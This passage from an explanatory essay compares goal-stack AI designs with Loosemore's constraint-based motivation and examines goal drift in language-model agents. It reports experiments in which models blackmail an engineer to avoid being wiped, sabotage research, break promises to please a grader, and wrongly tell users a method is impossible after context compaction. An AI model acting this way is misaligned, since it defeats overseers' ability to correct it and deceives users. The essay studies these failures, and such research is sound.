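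He thought evolution gave people selfish and aggressive modules alongside the kind ones, so he didn't claim that people are safe. An AI without the nasty modules, in his view, would be "an altruistic saint". Wilson had already pointed out in 2005 that nobody knows how far the brain separates into modules like this. If kindness and aggression share much of their machinery, designers can't simply leave out the aggression.

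The Necker cube example supports Loosemore's claim that a system of many weak constraints can withstand small, scattered faults. But the cube also has two final states that the energy formula rates as equally good. Similarly, a system that starts with cruel motives would settle back towards cruelty, so the constraints can only preserve good motives that are already there.

Loosemore's opponents had noticed the same kind of stability. In *Summary*, a short mailing-list post, Yudkowsky (1999) advised designers to justify an AI's goals, which would distribute them through everything the AI knows. "Whack an integrated goal and it regenerates," he wrote. He kept the goals as explicit thoughts, so this kind of repair may not require many individually meaningless units.

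### A choice between two plans

Suppose an AI that wants people to be happy is comparing two plans. Plan A forces everyone onto the dopamine drip from the earlier dispute, and plan B asks people what they want. Each plan earns points for happiness and loses 0.5 points for every constraint it breaks, such as "don't deceive people" or "don't treat people against their will".

| Plan | Happiness | Constraints broken | Score |
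|---|---|---|---|
| A: force the drip | 10 | 40 | 10 − 20 = −10 |
| B: ask people | 6 | 2 | 6 − 1 = 5 |

Plan B wins comfortably. If one of the 40 constraints failed, plan A would still score −9.5. At least 31 would have to fail before plan A beat plan B's score of 5. If each had a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of 31 or more failing would be about 1 in 10²³.

But the constraints might not be independent. Suppose 35 of them rely on the AI's concept of consent, and the AI wrongly learns that sedated people consent to whatever happens to them. That one mistake makes all 35 fail together, so plan A scores 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 and wins, and the chance of disaster is now the chance of that mistake.

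A reader of Loosemore's 2015 essay raised this objection, saying he doubted that errors in different constraints would be unrelated. Loosemore replied that the constraints in such systems are small and extremely independent. He also said that nobody could mathematically guarantee that such a system would behave correctly, though he thought it might still be far more reliable than systems that come with guarantees. The dispute depends on how a real system would learn its constraints, which neither of them could show.

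A single large term can also outweigh the constraints even when all 40 are working. If the happiness term for plan A grows from 10 to 30, plan A scores 30 − 20 = 10 and beats plan B. Plan A wins whenever the term exceeds 25. Loosemore would say that happiness has then become a strong constraint, which his design excludes. But a designer would have to keep it weak, for instance by capping every term at 10. Safety would then depend as much on the cap as on the number of constraints.

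### Could weighted goal stacks do the same?

Mark, who answered Loosemore's criticism of Omohundro on the mailing list, thought goal-stack systems and MES designs were more alike than Loosemore claimed. He argued that every MES has an exactly equivalent utility function, the weighted sum of its urges and constraints. He thought a system with several weighted goal stacks could emulate any MES, and asked what a goal-stack system would then be unable to do.

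Mark is right about the utility function for the choice between plans A and B. It is U = h − 0.5n, where h is the happiness term and n is the number of broken constraints. A programmer could also emulate this function by giving happiness and each of the 40 constraints its own weighted goal stack. But the program would have to add up all the weights before choosing a plan, so that no single goal determines the choice, and an ordinary goal stack has no such step. TacAir-Soar's pilots had the same problem when they needed a turn that served two goals at once.

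The formula for U also leaves out how the system looks for plans. A program that maximises U would look for the highest-scoring plan it could find, even if that was a version of the drip with a happiness term of 30. A settling network stops at the first state it reaches that no unit can improve, so it might never come across the drip. The cube network, for example, can stop at 4.8 when 6.4 is available. Loosemore says that even if a swarm relaxation system calculated utilities, they wouldn't play a pivotal role in what it did next.

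Mark recognised this difference. He thought the MES was safer without a part that improved the whole system's efficiency, because such a part could become a single point of failure. But he expected that evolution would favour adding one, as would anybody who wanted the system to improve itself. He said that to optimise, the system would have to work out the utility function formed by its own urges and constraints. An MES that did so would become much more like the maximisers that Loosemore criticised.

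Noise also affects what the AI does, even when U stays the same. Suppose the AI chooses between the original plans A and B with the same odds as the network. Their scores differ by 15, so at a temperature of 1 the odds favour plan B by about 3.3 million to 1. At a temperature of 5 the odds fall to about 20 to 1, and the AI chooses plan A, forcing the drip on people, about once in every 21 choices.

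The most important omission is learning. Settling changes a network's activations but not its weights. Learning changes the weights, which changes the states the network settles into. If experience reduced the penalty for each broken constraint from 0.5 to 0.1, plan A would score 10 − 4 = 6 and plan B would score 6 − 0.2 = 5.8. The AI would then choose plan A, the drip, although no constraint had failed outright, and settling wouldn't restore the old penalties.

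A programmer could also copy the MES's search, noise and learning, and the result would behave the same way. But the fact that one program can imitate another doesn't mean we can predict from the utility function alone how an MES will behave or how its motives will change.

### Do the motives drift?

Loosemore gave different answers at different times. In 2005 he wrote that an AI able to understand and alter its motives would end up with ones "quite probably not determined by the motivations it starts with". He imagined an AI that starts with only curiosity and realises it could choose to enjoy anything. Some choices, such as a love of making paperclips, might lead it to wipe out all conscious life, while compassion would limit its later choices. He thought the AI would be slightly inclined to choose compassion, though he didn't claim that it had to.

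By 2011 Loosemore expected no drift in an AI's motives. He wrote that if the AI could redesign itself, it would always want to keep its motives consistent with the original ones. This is very close to Omohundro's prediction that AIs will protect their goals, which Loosemore had rejected for an MES because a person can consider being rewired to enjoy something new. It is hard to guarantee that a system open to such rewiring won't drift, and he didn't explain how that could be done.

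Pei Wang also favours many competing goals, but he expects them to drift. In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012), he warns that the goals an AGI derives may conflict with those its designers gave it, much as a goal in NARS can persist after its original purpose is gone.

*A General Theory of Intelligence* explains how NARS combines its goals. Before acting on a derived goal, NARS uses it to adjust the desire-value that determines whether it will pursue an event. This value reflects all the goals NARS has considered so far.

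For example, a hospital robot that works this way might have the goal of helping a patient recover. From this it derives the goal of keeping her in bed, and a second goal, relieving her pain, raises the desire-value of bed rest further. Weeks later she needs to walk to regain her strength. Bed rest may still have a high desire-value, so the robot tries to keep her in bed, which now works against its original goal.

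Combining many goals in one value helps NARS avoid rash actions, because a conflict with one goal can cancel an action's support from another. But it doesn't keep the result faithful to the original goals. Wang accepts this because, he argues, a system limited to goals it could prove consistent with the originals would be no more intelligent than an ordinary computer program. He points out that people also enjoy music and games for their own sake, whatever purpose these once served. He proposes guiding both the system's first goals and its experience, and preventing any dangerous goal from becoming dominant.

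### Fixed goals and flexible ones

A designer might try to avoid drift by fixing the goals permanently. Herd, Read and colleagues, in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (2018), argue that this prevents one kind of change and makes another more dangerous. They distinguish four ways in which an agent's effective goals can change:

| Change | Example | Goals fixed in advance | Human-like motives |
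|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift: the agent comes to want something new | A person learns to like mushrooms | No risk | High risk |
| Representation drift: a concept in the goal changes its meaning | A person decides that cows count as pets | Potentially catastrophic | Much lower risk |
| Motivation hacking: the agent edits its own motives | A person takes a drug for pleasure | Lower risk | Higher risk |
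| Representation hacking: the agent makes its goals seem fulfilled | An agent that values rabbits simulates them instead of caring for real ones | Lower risk, if the goals exclude simulations | Higher risk |

Human-like motives spread by association. Something that often leads to a reward, such as money, becomes rewarding itself. This creates new wants, but it also gives old values more than one source of support. Herd and colleagues give the example of a Christian who loses his faith but still believes in helping the poor. He first valued helping them because of his religion, but now he values it directly.

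They describe Loosemore's design as a variant of this idea, though they say they may not have understood it fully. On their reading, the AI would care about so many concepts that a change in the meaning of any one would hardly move the "center of gravity" of the whole set. In the invented example, losing one constraint moved plan A's score by only half a point. But association can also shift the centre of gravity, as it did when experience reduced all the penalties.

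Fixed goals have an advantage when an agent could tamper with itself. Herd and colleagues imagine a device that would keep a person in permanent ecstasy with no ill effects. Someone who judged the offer by her present goals would refuse, because she would stop pursuing them once she used the device, while someone who chose whatever gave her the most future pleasure would accept. An agent can choose as the first person does by predicting each action's effects on the world and judging them by its present goals.

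Predicting everything in such detail takes a lot of computing power. One proposed compromise is for the agent to use quick, learned values to decide what to think about, but to make full predictions before it acts. This would let it think efficiently while more carefully checking actions such as editing its own motives.

They based their analysis on reasoning and evidence about human brains, and didn't test either kind of agent. They lean towards the human-like approach, partly because they think most people, given almost unlimited power, would use it to help others. Loosemore was less trusting, so he wanted to leave out the selfish and aggressive modules.

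### Stability has costs

Muraven (2017), in *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, makes a similar case from research on human self-control. If an agent has many independent goals, a badly specified one has less effect on its overall behaviour. Muraven also proposes adding a form of fatigue, so that the longer an agent suppresses its other goals to pursue one, the more likely it becomes to switch to another.

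Fatigue would limit an obsession. Even if the happiness term grew to 30, the AI would turn to something else after a while. But this helps only if the AI switches before it can do the harm, and a fast machine might install the drips first.

Muraven admits that such an agent would be easily distracted, less efficient and prone to giving up. Its designers might have to check every copy separately, because each would develop its goals through its own training. He expects that changing or removing a goal after training would probably make the whole system fail. He counts this resistance to change as a strength because it makes tampering harder, but it would also make it harder for the designers to correct a mistake.

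### What nobody has tested

Loosemore said on his website that his research indicated human-like motivation could be "extremely stable", but he published neither a working system nor a test of its stability. He said he was keeping most of the design private because the mechanisms that made it safe would also make it powerful. He pointed instead to human minds as existing swarm relaxation systems. Even if human minds do work this way, they show only that the design can produce intelligence, because none of them is the modified version, without selfishness or aggression, that he said would be safe.

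In the virtual-world experiments he proposed in 2005, researchers would have watched how simple artificial minds with different motives cooperated, responded to threats and broke down. In a test like this, researchers could also damage constraints, first one at a time and then in related groups, to see whether the system recovers in both cases. Wilson considered the plan unsafe and also doubted that results from such small systems would apply to a far more capable one.

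## Do today's language-model agents run on a written top-level goal?

Today's language-model agents run only partly on a written top-level goal. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly chooses actions, uses tools and acts on the results. It receives its task as text and splits it into subgoals, much as a goal-stack program does. But the model also has tendencies from its training that nobody wrote down as a goal. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, the same written goal led to very different behaviour depending on how developers had trained the model and what else it had just read.

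### A to-do list compared with a stack

Suppose a user types this request to a coding agent: "Make the search page load in under a second, but don't change the database." The agent writes itself a to-do list:

1. measure how long the page takes to load
2. find the slow part
3. speed it up
4. measure again

The agent might hand item 2 on its list to a subagent, a separate run of the model that starts with only the instructions the first agent gives it. The subagent reads the code, runs tests and reports that one database query takes three seconds. The first agent ticks off item 2 and goes on to item 3.

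According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), widely used agent systems split a goal into subgoals in this way and check that the agent has met its goals before it declares the task complete. The table compares such an agent with a goal-stack planner.

| | Goal-stack planner | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it pushes | A sentence in a formal language | An item on a list, or instructions to a subagent, in ordinary language |
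| Where subgoals come from | The preconditions of operators | The model writes them |
| What it works on | Only the top goal | Any item the model chooses |
| What pops a goal | The facts make it true | The model ticks it off, or a subagent reports back |
| Who judges success | A fixed test | Usually the model, sometimes a test or another model |
| What happens to waiting goals | They stay on the stack unchanged | They stay in the text until something shortens it |

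The subagent works most like a stack, because the parent task waits for its report and then continues. The to-do list is less like one, because the model can read the whole list at once and so can reorder the items, drop one, or notice that one step would undo another. A strict stack doesn't allow this, which is why it wasted actions on the three-block problem. The list is more like the pool of goals that some Soar programmers used instead of a stack.

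The agent also has to interpret a goal written in English to judge whether it has succeeded, whereas STRIPS tried to prove its goal from a list of facts. The slow query would run faster with an index, a kind of lookup table stored in the database, but it isn't obvious whether adding one counts as changing the database. The agent can guess what the user meant or ask, but the subagent can do neither if it never saw the user's request. If the first agent didn't pass on the rule against changing the database, the subagent could add the index without breaking any instruction it had received.

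*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes two research systems that make the nesting more explicit. In Context-Folding, an agent branches off to do a subtask and, when it finishes, replaces the steps with a short summary. This is like pushing a goal onto a stack and popping it off, except that the summary remains. A Recursive Language Model stores a long input outside the text it is reading, examines it with code, and calls itself on the parts it needs.

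Such designs exist because a single summary can lose too much. Salle and colleagues cite tests of a GPT-5 agent that summarised its input as it went along. It scored 70.5 on a set of web research questions, but only 0.1 on a task where the answer depended on almost every line of the input.

### When the goals no longer fit

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. For an agent, this text serves as its stack. *Slipstream* (2026) describes it as the agent's "working state", which includes its "unresolved subgoals". When the window is nearly full, most agent programs replace the older text with a summary, a step called compaction. A goal-stack planner never summarises its goals, so the top-level goal stays exactly as the user wrote it, however many subgoals the planner adds.

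In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) studied a case in which compaction made an agent abandon its plan. A user, played by another AI, complained that text copied from a terminal window came with stray line breaks and spaces. The agent, running on the model Qwen3.8-27B, found a way to clean the text as it was copied and decided in its reasoning to use it. Compaction happened before it wrote the code. The agent then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the direct method was impossible.

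Woolford and Suzuki saved the session just before compaction and ran it forward many times with different methods:

| What the agent could see afterwards | Runs that kept to the plan |
|---|---|
| The full history, with no compaction | 15 of 15 |
| All the user's messages and the agent's visible words, in order | 24 of 35 |
| A shortened digest of the record | 12 of 35 |
| A summary written by the model | 13 of 35 |

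Woolford and Suzuki repeated part of the experiment with GPT-6.1 Terra, an OpenAI model. With a model-written summary, it kept to the plan in none of 20 runs. Every summary described the earlier work as a finished investigation that had found no direct method. With a version of the method in the table's second row, the model kept to the plan in 14 of 20 runs. Woolford and Suzuki designed that method themselves, and all the runs started from one session. But they registered their predictions in advance and hid the methods from the AI models that scored the results.

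The agent's decision has been compared to an intention in a belief-desire-intention agent, which the agent should not reconsider without a new reason. PRS and its successors kept intentions in a data structure, but after compaction a language-model agent has to work out what it intended from what remains of the record, as someone might work out a colleague's intentions from their notes.

Compaction also loses some kinds of instruction more than others. Salle and colleagues used a language model to list 269 constraints that users had set before a compaction in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary dropped only 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. A summary would probably keep "make the search page load in under a second", but would be much more likely to drop "don't change the database".

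Weld and Etzioni's *dont-disturb* conditions stayed in force throughout a plan, but a language-model agent given the same protections in its instructions can lose them partway through a task.

The losses also build up over repeated summaries. In another test, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as not copying the original. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. The agents that cheated had started before the first summary, so the missing rules can't explain why they began.

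The agents' scores showed little sign of these losses. For the two models with the largest context windows for which the test was informative, frequent compaction made no measurable difference to performance. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent can recover most of what it needs by rereading its files, which show what it has built so far. People interrupted during a puzzle similarly used objects around them as reminders. But if an agent was told not to touch a file, nothing in the file will remind it of that instruction.

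*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports a similar loss in a long conversation that contained 20 project decisions, such as a client's veto of a particular database. After three rounds of compaction, 46% of the decisions survived. The model replaced the missing ones with common defaults without expressing any doubt.

An agent can also continue for too long. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that agents working from a summary more often kept acting when they should have stopped. The equivalent in a goal stack would be failing to pop a goal that was already true.

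### Goal drift

An agent can depart from its goal even when the goal is still in its input. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this goal drift. They had language models manage the investments of a fictional company, Apex Capital. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the input, gave each agent a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then came under pressure from news articles and emails to pursue profit instead, though none ordered it to change its goal.

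The drift score compares the agent's investments under pressure with those it makes without pressure. If it puts 80% of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. With a plain statement of the goal, four models from 2024 scored between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was low emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was profit. Reminding the agent that this was its "one and only goal" reduced the drift considerably.

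Another test required the agent to switch to a temporary goal and back, as push and pop do in a goal stack. The agent had to pursue profit temporarily as a means to its original goal of cutting emissions. Once the fund passed a certain size, the agent had to notice this, return to the original goal and sell its high-emission shares. A goal-stack program would return automatically as soon as the temporary goal was met.

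Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right shares after the switch in all 240 runs, even after 64 rounds of pursuing profit, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds. Agents were generally worse at selling shares they already held than at choosing new ones, so the temporary goal could keep affecting the fund after they stopped pursuing it.

Arike and colleagues then tested whether agents drifted because the goal was too far back in the text. They replaced the profit-seeking phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated word fragment, and most of the drift disappeared, suggesting that distance was not the main cause. When they filled the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not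 statistically significant.

A language model predicts what should come next in a text that includes its own earlier actions, so it can develop a habit of continuing what it has been doing. A planner like STRIPS has no such habit, however many times it has repeated an action.

Newer models resist direct pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the investment test with models released up to late 2025. All the models except GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. But some of the same models continued in the wrong direction when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Others seemed to recognise the correct goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently in this test.

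Menon and colleagues also had an agent pursue profit for 15 rounds, then rewrote its system prompt so that its goal was to minimise emissions. In a goal stack, replacing the top-level goal would redirect all later planning. GPT and Gemini models did switch at once, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could reason before acting. Without that reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, as did Qwen3-235B. In these two cases, the record of the agent's earlier behaviour influenced it more than the new written goal.

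An agent may have two written goals. When the system prompt set profit as the goal and the user's next message set low emissions, GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt every time, while several other models usually followed the user. This conflict doesn't arise in a goal stack because it has only one bottom goal.

Drift can also depend on what the instruction asks for. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), coding agents abandoned instructions that protected security or privacy less readily than instructions that went against either. Arike and colleagues had noticed something similar when writing their emails: an appeal to help pension funds influenced the agents more than a blunt demand for profit. In both cases, the agents seemed to bring their own preferences to the task.

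### The same goal after different training

An experiment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows how much those preferences matter. In one fictional scenario, the system prompt gives an AI the goal of serving American interests. The AI then learns from emails that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair.

Some models blackmail Kyle, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes the reasoning of one that did. The model started from its "primary goal of serving American interests", noted that it couldn't serve them if Kyle wiped it, and concluded that it had to stop him. Loosemore's opponents predicted this kind of reasoning, in which a written goal leads to self-preservation as a subgoal.

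Kutasov and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 4 extra training and left the goal in the scenario unchanged. They measured how often it misbehaved across three tests of this kind, involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime:

| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
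| Conversations in which the AI advises a person with an ethical dilemma | About 1% |

The conversations were the least like the tests, because the person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. They contained 3 million tokens (word fragments), whereas Kutasov and colleagues needed about 85 million tokens of test-like examples to get the same result.

In the blackmail scenario, a retrained model still has the goal of serving American interests, but it reasons that this "doesn't justify any means to achieve it" and accepts the shutdown. The written top-level goal is the same in both cases, so it can't explain why one model blackmails Kyle and the other doesn't.

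Kutasov and colleagues think the original model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in science fiction. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a different name. Training another model on documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

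Anthropic's constitution, its written account of how Claude should behave, doesn't work like a top-level goal, though one could argue that it is one. Anthropic says it offers "heuristics for weighing helpfulness against other values", which are closer to a set of weak constraints than to a single goal. More importantly, the constitution affects Claude through training, and training can fail to produce what the text describes. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on it gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and when asked what they themselves believed.

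Training also sometimes works only in situations like those it covered. The examples that resembled the tests improved the test scores but didn't reduce misbehaviour in a broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

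### A motive that nobody wrote

Developers also train models to complete tasks, usually with reinforcement learning in which an automated grader sets the reward. The model might learn to do the task well, or it might learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards only good work.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. The documents taught one copy that the grader wanted one thing and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite, and taught the other copy the reverse. If the model tries to please the grader, both copies should follow the preference they were taught the grader has.

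The researchers began with trivial coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, because neither option is better. To check the method, they trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please in most cases, but for the version trained to please users, it slightly favoured the grader on three of the four tests.

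They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
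|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the model also believed that OpenAI's leadership and the grader wanted opposite things, so the late version was following the grader over the leadership. In one transcript, it recalled that the leadership treats a broken promise as a serious failure, reasoned that the grader would only run its tests, and decided to break the promise.

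A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. In the tests of coding style, the model also sided more with the grader as training went on, but the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main sets of tasks. The results apply to versions of o3 without safety training, so they don't show how often the released model behaved this way.

Nobody gave o3 the goal "please the grader". Højmark and colleagues think it arises because tracking the grader is a good way to score highly on almost any task. They don't claim to know whether o3 pursued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. In a goal stack, we could tell which by looking at what lies beneath the goal, but in a trained model both can produce the same behaviour.

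### Is there a goal slot?

STRIPS stores its goal separately, so the user can replace On(R, G) with On(B, R) without changing the theorem prover, the operators or the search. Researchers disagree about whether a trained network has a similar "goal slot" that holds its goal separately from its knowledge and skills.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in 2024 that a neural network probably has no separate part that holds its goal. They were answering the argument that most goals a network could acquire would lead it to deceive its developers, which seems to depend on the idea that training fills a slot with one goal out of many. They pointed out that networks trained as a whole tend to beat systems that people have divided into separate parts. In their view, a system's goals are a description of how it behaves.

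Some alignment researchers reply that an AI can't solve new and difficult problems by habit alone, because it has to think of possible plans, predict their results, and judge which result is best. AlphaGo's successors have a separately trained part that evaluates positions. Language models have no such part, so the judgement may be spread through the whole network. On this view, a capable system can have a goal in the sense that matters for safety even if no specific part of it stores that goal.

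The philosopher Joe Carlsmith avoids much of the dispute. He notes that human behaviour also comes from a messy mix of processes rather than a neat set of parts, so finding the same in an AI wouldn't show that its motives are alien. He thinks what matters is how the whole system behaves, especially when it could do serious harm.

Studies of models' internal activity give some evidence but don't settle the question. Højmark and colleagues summarise Anthropic's findings on Claude Fable 5. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity could detect whether it was in a setting where cheating was easy or hard. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

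So the model has an internal representation of the grader that affects what it does, but this doesn't make the representation a goal slot. A chess player would also behave differently if she couldn't think about her opponent, even though her opponent isn't her goal. To show that the model has a goal slot, researchers would have to replace the slot's contents and find that the model pursued the new goal with all its old skills.

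Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its processing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a version that picks up the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Even a perfect readout would leave a similar problem, because a model that represents profit may or may not have it as a goal.

A full account of how a network works might answer this question, but the main interpretability teams have moved away from seeking one. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team now puts more effort into work that could help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

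One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. A language-model agent's to-do list may therefore leave out the reason it acted. SHRDLU, by contrast, could explain why it moved a block by looking up the goals that had made it do so.

For everyday tasks, the prompt works somewhat like a goal slot. A user can ask the same model to speed up a web page or plan a holiday, and it will apply the same knowledge to either. But a user can't remove a model's tendency to please graders by editing the prompt, because the tendency isn't stored there.

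### Does Loosemore's charge still apply?

The main arguments that AI will be dangerous no longer rely on the assumption Loosemore attributed to them, that the machine has written goals and subgoals. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training will give AIs a complicated mix of strange drives, because those drives happened to earn high scores. They expect these drives to lead to catastrophe once the AIs are much more powerful. Their argument doesn't assume that a programmer writes a goal, and part of their worry is that nobody can write one into a system built this way.

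Carlsmith disputes their conclusion but also starts from goals that training produces. He accepts that an AI's motives may be strange, and thinks this would be disastrous if the AI pursued its own long-term aims as hard as it could. But he thinks developers could instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, which could be safe even if its other motives were strange. He also notes that language models learn human concepts such as honesty early in training, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives, although Bensinger's genie example showed that knowing a concept doesn't guarantee this.

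The two responses to Kyle in the experiments support Loosemore's claim that a goal sentence doesn't determine what a machine will do. Trained networks also resemble his alternative more than they resemble STRIPS, since their tendencies are spread over many units that mean little individually.

But he expected a system like that to keep its motives stable, and o3's motives changed during training. By the late stage, its beliefs about the grader had a much larger effect on whether it kept a promise.
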